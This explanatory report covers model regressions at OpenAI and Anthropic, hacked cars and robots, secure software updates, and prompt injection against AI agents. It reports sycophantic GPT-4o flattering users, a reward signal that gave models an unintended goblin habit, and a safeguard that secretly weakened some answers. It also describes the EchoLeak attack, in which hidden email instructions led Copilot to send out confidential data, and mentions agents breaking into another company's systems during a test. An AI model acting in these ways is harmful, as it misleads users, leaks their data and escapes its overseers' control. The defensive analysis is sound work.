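According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winning candidate, known inside OpenAI as HH, also made users more likely to come back every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

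The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had identified the problem fairly precisely before the release. It had no release test that could have settled the matter, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

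OpenAI could have treated the testers' objection as a reason to wait and measure how often the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong. That test would have taken little time compared with training the candidate model. This doesn't mean a few testers should always overrule the users. Staff have their own tastes, and a team that could veto any change of tone would probably block some good updates.

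### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night staff edited the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

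OpenAI described the older version as more balanced in both post-mortems, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and programming, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. When a fault has built up over several updates, a rollback may have to go back months to remove it.

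The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update ran for only about four days, so it can hardly explain most of these cases, and the cases do not prove that flattery caused any particular crisis. But they make it more serious that OpenAI left a sycophantic version in place. OpenAI made a more lasting fix in August 2025, when it replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

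OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to block releases over behaviour such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise to block releases matters most, because it would have stopped the April release, but it depends on managers being willing to reject an update that raises usage. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced severe competitive pressure, and a linked memo set a target of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

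### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's trouble in August 2025 involved no new model. Engineers introduced three faults into the serving software within three weeks.

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8 percent of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). The share began to climb after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to how they spread work across servers. It reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

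About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect this many users. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 44 independent requests has a 30 percent chance of meeting the fault, and at 16 percent it takes only two requests. In practice, a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google. It peaked at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

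On 25 August engineers misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The third fault, which made likely words go missing, also dates from 25 or 26 August and came from an attempted repair. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because two parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers installed a workaround, then removed it in August after making a change that they believed had fixed the precision problem.

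The workaround had also been hiding a different fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. With some models and workloads, that method returned completely wrong results. If a model gives "Paris" a 98 percent chance of being the next word and the software drops it, the model has to pick from words that share the other 2 percent. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on a debugging tool. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

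### Why the tests missed them

Suppose Anthropic had sent 100 test prompts through the live service in mid-August. The chance that at least one would have gone to the wrong server is

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

or about 55 percent. Even then the tester would have had a single odd answer, and a healthy model gives odd answers now and then.

A scored test needs far more prompts than this. If the model normally passes 80 percent of its tests and, at worst, fails every test the fault affects, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would lower its score to 79.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, engineers would need about 60,000 prompts before the change and another 60,000 after it. If the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the score would fall to 67 percent, and about 180 prompts each time would be enough.

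The first fault lay in how the live service routed its traffic, so tests on separate servers could not have found it. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also admits that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss errors made along the way.

User complaints are noisy in the same way. If 1 percent of good answers and 5 percent of faulty ones led to a complaint, the routing fault would have raised complaints by about 3 percent in early August and by 64 percent in the worst hour. Consistent with this, users began to report problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not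 immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

Privacy rules slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read a conversation, especially one that the user has not submitted as feedback. Engineers who heard that Claude had got worse often could not open those conversations and look for a pattern. The rule is worth having despite the delay, because people tell chat assistants things they would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic can reduce the delay by having software look for signs of a fault, and it added an automatic test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also asks users to send bad answers through the feedback button.

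Anthropic dealt with the stray characters in stages. In a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 had performed worse for 56.5 hours, ending early on 28 August, and that the company had rolled back the software responsible. The dates match those of the stray characters in that model. In Sonnet 4, the same fault continued until 2 September.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that a fault had affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August and was resolved as of 4 September. It thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped to isolate the fault. According to the post-mortem, engineers began to install the fix on 4 September, and it reached all of Anthropic's own service on 16 September and Amazon's two days later.

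### Has detection become faster?

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default effort, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it tried to save computing by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between actions.

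The deletion fault got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that users had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop.

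InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms, depending on when and how they used the program. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the company published its explanation. Users were better at noticing the decline than at finding its cause. On Hacker News, a Claude Code team member who posts as bcherny thanked one user for a detailed analysis, but replied that a suspected setting only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it.

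OpenAI's post-mortem from the same month, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), describes a fault in the model itself. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. After releasing GPT-5.4, they found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". A reward signal for nerdiness had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because engineers reused the model's own answers as training examples.

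OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward signal and filtered the training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so staff added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its programming assistant.

| Fault | Began | Repair or rollback | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | From 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
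| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September 2025 | 3 to 8 days |
| Claude: missing likely words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 | 9 to 18 days |
| GPT-5.1 and later: goblins | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026 | About 4 months |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
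| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

These dates give no sign that detection became faster between 2025 and 2026. The comparison is rough, because companies sometimes notice a fault well before they repair it. Users objected to the lower effort setting soon after 4 March, but Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find before reversing it. OpenAI knew about the goblins for months and did not think them urgent. The length limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced it. Companies also have little reason to write a post-mortem about a fault they catch within an hour, so any faults caught by better tests would be missing from the table.

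Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code together with related code. Opus 4.7 found the deletion fault, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew the code was faulty, and the company does not say how many false alarms such a reviewer raises. Anthropic also promised to release changes more gradually where they might make the model less capable, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

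### The dispute over silent updates

After the GPT-4o rollback, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asked for a simple change log and the option to defer or decline an update. Another asked how the model differed from one day to the next and complained that "a twitter post is not sufficient". OpenAI conceded that it had not properly announced the update, because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. On X, Altman had said only that the update improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality.

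A person who has learned how to get good results from an assistant can lose them overnight if the company changes it, so users benefit from being told about changes. Telling them also helps the company fix problems. In August 2025, Anthropic had trouble connecting complaints with its own recent changes, and users with a dated list of those changes could have made some of the connections.

Quick, unannounced repairs are easiest to justify in an emergency. If OpenAI had been required to give users a week's warning before editing the system prompt, the flattery would have continued for another week. A right to decline updates is even harder to defend than a right to advance warning, because the people most attached to a flattering version may be the ones it harms. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said they felt they had lost a friend.

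Neither argument justifies keeping a change secret once it is in place. A company that edits a prompt at midnight can publish a note in the morning. For a planned update, it can publish the note in advance and say what got worse.

OpenAI came close to this on 29 October 2026, when it gave ChatGPT's free users a version of GPT-6 Luna with shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that this version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the August model. Answers to health questions became 12 percent shorter, and the score on the company's health test fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart and gave no comparison to show that the new version flattered people less.

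In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers about building advanced language models without telling the user, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's technical report, estimated that it would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, and argued that it would avoid helping those most willing to break the company's terms of use. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to tell users each time the safeguard was triggered and to pass those requests openly to an older model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for "the wrong tradeoff".

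The hidden version of the restriction would have made maintenance harder as well as annoying researchers. Anthropic depends on users to report bad answers, and users who can't tell a fault from a safeguard will report both or stop reporting. Weeks earlier, the company had assured Claude Code's users that it never intentionally degraded its models. It was responding to a suspicion that it cut quality on purpose. Restricting one kind of request is different, but hiding the restriction makes any such assurance harder to believe.

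Programmers who pay to use a model through an API, which lets their own software call the model, can often choose a dated version and keep using it. This protects them from new weights and from changes to the chat product's system prompt. It did not protect them in August 2025, because the fault was in the software that served Sonnet 4, while the model itself was unchanged.

The protection also ends when the model is retired. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 30 November 2026 as the tentative retirement date for a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025, 14 months earlier. Most requests for a retired model fail. From 1 December, Google plans to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model instead, so a customer's program will keep running, but its answers, speed and cost will change. A failed request is more disruptive, but a programmer notices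 it the same day.

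## Hacked cars, robots and vacuum cleaners

OpenAI could return every ChatGPT user to an earlier model in about a day because the model runs on computers the company controls. A car or household robot carries much of its software with it and may be in somebody's garage or living room. To fix a weakness in that software, the maker has to write a patch and get it onto every machine.

Manufacturers handled the repair differently in three well-known cases. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler mailed the repair on USB drives to the owners of 1.4 million vehicles. In September 2025, the Chinese robot maker Unitree promised an update, but outside researchers had apparently still not seen it a year later. In February 2026, the Chinese drone company DJI repaired a fault in its robot vacuum cleaner without owners having to do anything.

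### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used laptops to take control of a Jeep while a reporter was driving it, according to Claims Journal (2015). They got in through Uconnect, a touchscreen radio with its own mobile connection. The Jeep needed a human driver, so it was not an autonomous system, but software could operate its brakes and steering. A US government advisory, ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), warned that an attacker could reach both through Uconnect without authentication.

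Fiat Chrysler's American company had known about part of the problem for 18 months. FCA US (2015) told NHTSA that it first learned of it in January 2014, when an outside tester found that the radio had an open communications port that accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. The supplier began work on a fix at once, and vehicles built from July 2014 had the port closed. Owners of vehicles already on the road could not get the same repair until 16 July 2015.

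On 21 July a magazine described the researchers' demonstration, and NHTSA asked for a recall the same day. Sprint, the mobile network that connected the cars, then blocked traffic to the port, first in one test market and on 23 July nationwide. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) said the block required nothing from customers or dealers. The block stopped long-range attacks on the vehicles even though most of them still had the old software.

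Updating that software took much longer. Owners could download it onto a USB drive, visit a dealer, or wait for a drive in the mail. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 537,305 vehicles, or 38 percent, had been remedied by October 2015. The share reached 68 percent in January 2016, 96 percent that October and almost 99 percent in July 2017. Without Sprint's block, about 879,000 vehicles would still have been open to a long-range attack three months after the patch came out.

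Dark Reading's *Car Hacking Shifts Into High Gear* reported a complaint that the company's first notice described an improvement to the radio and never mentioned security. An owner whose radio worked would have had little reason to act on it.

The block also left the weakness in place. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) estimates that an attacker within about 30 metres could still have got into the roughly 3 percent of vehicles whose owners paid for a mobile hotspot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) states that a further block dealt with short-range access on 27 July. The agency reviewed 30 complaints and reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them submitted after the magazine article, and confirmed none. It also checked which other vehicles had the radio, and the company recalled another 7,810.

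### Unitree's robots, 2025

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a weakness in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a Unitree robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the weakness gave an attacker complete control of the company's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could also infect others within Bluetooth range without human help.

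According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. On 20 July the company told them that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped responding that month, and the researchers published on 20 September.

Nine days later Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future", according to PC Gamer's *Horrible news* (2025). A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) relayed a report that independent researchers had not documented a public patch. This account is second-hand, and Unitree may have changed some robots without announcing it. But an owner who cannot identify a repaired version cannot tell whether a robot is safe.

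Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." A robotics laboratory can do that, but most people who buy a robot dog can't.

### DJI's vacuum cleaner, 2026

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. A post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) puts the number above 10,000.

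He could see through the cameras, listen through the microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL (2026) explains that he had used only his own vacuum cleaner's credentials. DJI's server checked that he was a genuine customer but not which vacuum cleaner he owned. A strong Wi-Fi password would not have protected the other owners, because their vacuum cleaners were sending the data to DJI as intended.

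DJI says it found the fault itself in late January and released automatic updates on 8 and 10 February, according to Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* (2026). The post quoted by Popular Science credits Azdoufal with finding and reporting the fault. Gadget Review adds that the first updates left some problems unfixed, including a way to watch a vacuum cleaner's video without its PIN and a second serious weakness that the finders had not made public.

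| | Jeep Cherokee and related models | Unitree robots | DJI Romo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | An outside tester in 2014, then Miller and Valasek | Makris and Finisterre | Azdoufal, though DJI says it found the fault itself |
| Within an attacker's reach | Brakes, steering, dashboard | Complete control, and other robots nearby | Cameras, microphones, floor plans, movement |
| Route of the repair | Block by the mobile network, then USB drive, download or dealer | Promised software update | Automatic updates and a change on DJI's servers |
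| Time taken | 18 months to the network block, then two years to update almost 99 percent | No public patch documented 16 months after the first report | About two weeks, with some faults left |
| Owners' part | Install the software | Turn off Bluetooth and isolate the robot | None |

### When nobody is beside the machine

A hacked robot can hurt somebody. Olivier Laflamme, a researcher who found further weaknesses in Unitree's G1 in 2026, warned that an attacker could switch off its collision detection. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his estimate that the G1 weighs about 90 pounds, enough to do serious damage if it runs into a child.

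The driver of the hacked Jeep knew that something was wrong, but a robot patrolling a warehouse at night may have nobody nearby to notice an attack. An attacker who controls the robot's software can also falsify its reports to the people monitoring it. Laflamme lists the robot's onboard AI models and its perception among the things an attacker could alter. This is a good reason to give a robot a stop button that works without its software and to monitor it partly from outside, for example with a fixed camera.

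Cameras and microphones make a machine worth attacking even if it never moves. Azdoufal's access would have let a burglar learn the layout of a home and check whether anyone was in.

In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss add that machines with less human oversight usually have more connections to other systems, because they handle data that a person used to handle. An attacker may target a police drone only because it is the least-protected device with access to the dispatch network. Makris had a similar worry about the Nottinghamshire police in England, who were testing a Unitree Go2. He says that he tried to warn them before publishing and that they ignored him.

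These are mostly demonstrations of what an attacker could do. Laflamme tried robot-to-robot infection on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a real warehouse.

### Why one weakness exposes a whole fleet

If every vacuum cleaner had a different weakness and an attacker needed an hour to break into each, reaching 7,000 of them would take more than nine months of continuous work. If they all shared one weakness, the attacker would have to do the difficult work only once. FCA US stressed in its recall filing that exploiting the Jeep weakness had required physical access to a vehicle and a long time writing code. The research did require both, but the finished attack worked remotely on cars the researchers had never touched.

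Makers share software and parts across models because one codebase is cheaper to test and maintain than four, and one patch can fix every model. But the models can also share a weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry on the Unitree weakness, lists the firmware of all four models as vulnerable. Similarly, a weakness in Harman's radio affected Jeeps, Dodges, Chryslers and Ram trucks.

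Makers can run the same code on every machine without giving them all the same secret keys. Unitree built the same encryption keys into its robots, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them against the others. If each robot had its own key, taking one apart would reveal only that robot's key. A server should also check that the account used to request access to a machine's camera belongs to the machine's owner, a check DJI had left out.

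### Where the maker can make the repair

A fault on the maker's own server is the easiest to repair because changing that one system protects every customer at once. Sprint's block also protected every customer at once, although the server belonged to another company and the cars remained vulnerable if an attacker found another way in.

A fault in the machine's own software needs a patch on every unit, but some units will be switched off or out of range, and some owners will refuse the update. Laflamme's work on the G1 allows an unusually direct comparison with cloud faults, because he reported both kinds to Unitree. The company's cloud service gave robots' keys to any customer without checking ownership. Unitree fixed that fault within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for his findings, and he praised its cooperation. The faults on the robot itself lasted longer. The Hacker News'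 *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that a repaired version was available to owners when Laflamme published in late August.

Hardware faults are the hardest to fix. Many chips contain a small startup program that the factory writes permanently, so no update can correct a mistake in it. The maker may be able to work around the mistake in other software. Otherwise it has to replace the part or the whole machine, either by sending a technician or by having the machine shipped to a depot. A company like Waymo that owns its fleet can do this during routine servicing, but for the maker of a cheap household robot, the repair may cost more than the robot.

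### A secure update, step by step

Suppose a company has 100,000 delivery robots running version 11 of its software, and version 12 contains a patch for a serious weakness.

The company first **signs** the new version. A program calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The company then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Every robot holds a matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them.

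When a robot downloads version 12, it checks the signature by calculating the software's fingerprint itself and confirming that the signature matches. If an attacker changed the software during the download, the two will not match and the robot will not install it. The robot should repeat the check each time it starts, in case somebody altered the software after installation.

Version 11 also has a valid signature, so an attacker could install it on an updated robot and exploit the old weakness. To prevent this, the robot stores a minimum version number in protected memory and won't install anything older. This also rules out an ordinary rollback. If version 12 turns out to damage the motors, the company has to patch the weakness in version 11's code and sign the result as version 13.

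The robot installs version 12 in a spare part of its memory and **keeps version 11 as a backup**. It then restarts and tests its motors, sensors and network connection. If a test fails, or the battery dies halfway, it goes back to version 11 and reports the failure. The robot raises its minimum version number only after version 12 has run properly for a while. If it waited much longer, an attacker who could make version 12 crash might force it back to version 11, which is vulnerable.

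Finally, the company **releases the update in stages**. Suppose version 12 leaves one robot in 500 unable to move. If the company updates 1,000 robots first, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

so the company will probably find the problem after losing about two robots instead of 200. If none of the 1,000 fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the same formula as for Waymo's clean miles. That would be 300 robots across the fleet, which is why a careful company would try perhaps 10,000 next.

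When a staged update fixes a security weakness, the robots that receive it last stay vulnerable until it arrives, and attackers can compare versions 11 and 12 to find out what the patch fixed. The company therefore has to move through the stages faster for a serious security patch than for a new feature, and accept a greater risk of breaking something.

### Attacks on the update channel

An attacker who controls a maker's updates can send any software to every machine, and the machines will install it like a normal update. The attacker can also block later fixes. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that someone with control of a Unitree robot could block new firmware without the owner knowing, so the promised patch would never arrive.

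Some makers have protected their update channels poorly. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's update packages and that the robots would still accept them as genuine. Unitree had encrypted the packages, but attackers could obtain the key material. Encryption is meant to hide a package's contents, and only a signature made with a key that never leaves the maker shows who produced it. The entry covers all Unitree products as of February 2026 but notes that nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered package without the owner's knowledge. FJDynamics, which makes automatic steering for tractors, disclosed in *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability* (2025) that its devices installed app updates without verifying them.

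Fiat Chrysler's USB drives had a similar problem, because owners could not easily distinguish a genuine drive from a criminal's imitation. ICS-CERT advised people not to insert USB drives of unknown origin into their vehicles just as the company was mailing drives to more than a million owners.

Signatures move much of the risk to the secret key. A maker can keep the key on a device without an internet connection and require two employees to approve each use, so that one stolen password or one dishonest engineer is not enough to sign a malicious update. But a signature shows only where software came from. Waymo produced its faulty school-bus release itself, so a valid signature would not have made it safer.

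### Telling the maker, and telling everyone

Researchers who find a vulnerability usually report it to the maker privately and agree on a publication date, so that a patch is ready by then. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) describes this practice and explains why researchers publish anyway when a maker does not cooperate.

Publishing a security flaw informs attackers as well as owners. After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler told Claims Journal that it opposed "irresponsible disclosure of explicit 'how-to' information that could help criminals". This is a reasonable objection to publishing working attack code before a patch exists, but it is weaker in the Jeep case because Miller and Valasek had been coordinating with the company for nearly nine months and held back the details until after the patch and Sprint's block.

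The dates also suggest that the company needed the pressure. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, the researchers contacted the company in October 2014 and said they would present their work at a conference in August 2015. The company released the patch for older vehicles about three weeks before that conference, and Sprint's network block came within two days of the magazine article. Some of the work was clearly under way already, but Sprint took two days to test and apply the block, and the company's chronology doesn't explain why nobody had arranged it in 2014.

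Publication did less for Unitree's customers. Unitree issued a statement within nine days, but nobody appears to have identified a patch. Meanwhile, any attacker could read about the weakness. Makris and Finisterre limited the harm somewhat by publishing a demonstration that only restarted the robot. They could also argue that silence would have left the Nottinghamshire police and everyone else who used the robots without any warning, perhaps for years. A researcher whose emails have gone unanswered for two months has no obviously better choice than to publish.

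### When support ends

A robot keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, but its existing security weaknesses remain, and nobody patches the ones that researchers find later. If the maker also shuts down its servers, the robot may lose its app, maps or remote assistance.

Owners may get little help with a security flaw, as happened with Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1. In 2025 researchers found that outsiders could see where the robots were and watch through their cameras without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The fix listed in the public catalogue was for owners to disable the responsible service themselves. Unitree denied planting a backdoor and blamed hackers who had obtained the key to an outside company's cloud service, according to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1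 Robot*.

An owner in this position can disconnect the machine, put it on a separate network, pay a specialist to repair it or scrap it. Disconnection works well for a vacuum cleaner that can navigate without the internet, but not for a delivery robot that has to call a remote worker when it gets stuck. Buyers can avoid some of these problems by asking when support ends before buying, and some laws now set a minimum support period.

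A maker that goes silent leaves its customers worse off than one that announces when support will end, because they keep waiting for a patch instead of planning a replacement.

### Automatic updates and the owner's control

The Jeep recall is good evidence for automatic updates. The hack was widely publicised and the repair was free, yet most owners had not installed it three months after its release. Few people will follow security news about their vacuum cleaner more closely than Jeep owners followed news about their cars, so a household robot should normally install security patches by itself while it is docked and not carrying anything.

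A factory has better reasons to delay an update. Its engineers may have tested a robot's speed and stopping distance around their own staff, and an update that changes either one makes those tests out of date. They may also have connected the robot to equipment that its maker has never seen. An overnight update could stop the production line or let it run unsafely. Hospitals first run a new sepsis model without showing its predictions to clinicians for the same reason.

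Waiting to install a patch is safest when the factory has other protection, such as an isolated network. The factory could install the patch on two robots, run them for a few days and then update the rest, with a deadline so that testing doesn't delay the full update indefinitely. Makers can help by releasing security patches separately from new features, because owners who have to accept a redesigned app or lose a useful function with every patch will learn to refuse the patches.

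A harder conflict concerns who may decide what software the machine runs. A robot that accepts only software signed by its maker keeps out attackers, but also owners who want to fix a weakness the maker has ignored. An owner could not follow Mayoral-Vilches's advice to hack the robot in order to secure it if the robot's signature checks were perfect.

One solution is to let an owner add a second trusted key by pressing a button inside the machine. An attacker on the internet cannot press it, but a thief or a dishonest employee could, and an owner might install something dangerous. For a heavy robot that works near the public, it may be sensible to let only qualified repairers add a key and to prevent any added software from changing the collision safeguards. The case for letting owners install their own software is much stronger for a vacuum cleaner, particularly once the maker has stopped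 sending patches.

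## AI agents with tools: hidden instructions and the Hugging Face breach

AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's files. One sentence in an email can change what an agent does next, yet the agent has no check for the text it reads like the signature check a well-designed robot makes before it installs new software. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Agents can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, after OpenAI's staff had investigated two earlier alarms.

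### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails, documents and chats. An attacker could exploit the weakness, which Aim Security called EchoLeak, by sending the worker an email containing hidden instructions. The worker did not have to open the email. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker's server. The attack could potentially expose anything Copilot could read for that worker.

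Microsoft closed the route on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no customer who had been attacked this way.

The attack worked because Copilot read text from strangers, had access to private information and could send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft blocked one way of sending information out, but a new feature could add another, and Copilot still has to read email from strangers to be useful.

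### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything else, such as a stranger's email, as a single sequence of tokens. It calculates each next token from the whole sequence. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that an agent's input may mix what the user wants with harmless web text, deceptive prompts and the output of a tool that an attacker controls.

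Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to ignore any instructions between the marks. This makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the model processes the marks as tokens, like the rest of the text, so nothing guarantees that it will ignore the instructions between them.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into the name box on a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the contents of the box to the database separately, so that the database treats the contents only as a name. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. The NCSC warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way the database attack is, and advised organisations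 to limit the damage it can do. The same month, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be completely solved.

An attacker who keeps trying has a reasonable chance of getting past even a good filter. If the filter stops 99 percent of attempts and the attacker sends 100 different emails, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice, the attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which improves their chances.

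### Containing the problem by design

In 2025, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich made one of the strongest claims that system design can solve the problem of hidden instructions. They accept that hidden text will sometimes fool a model, and their system, CaMeL, is meant to stop that from changing what the agent does.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

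Suppose a user asks the agent to send the latest contract to a colleague. The first model writes a program that finds the contract, looks up the colleague's address and sends the file. A sentence hidden in the contract cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never saw the contract. If an untrusted document supplies a false address, the rules can stop the agent from sending anything to that address.

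CaMeL completed 77 percent of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. That is a small loss for a company handling confidential documents. But the guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and hidden text can still cause a false summary. The design is less suited to tasks such as investigating a fault, where the agent may have to read a document before anyone can say what the next step should be. Somebody must also write the rules and update them whenever the agent gets a new tool, and rules that require too many confirmations would lead to approval fatigue.

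### What operators can do

Most operators buy agents whose design they cannot change, so they limit what the agents can do. Much of the official advice comes from ordinary computer security. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with six partner agencies, covers access limits, logs, rollback and retesting after each update.

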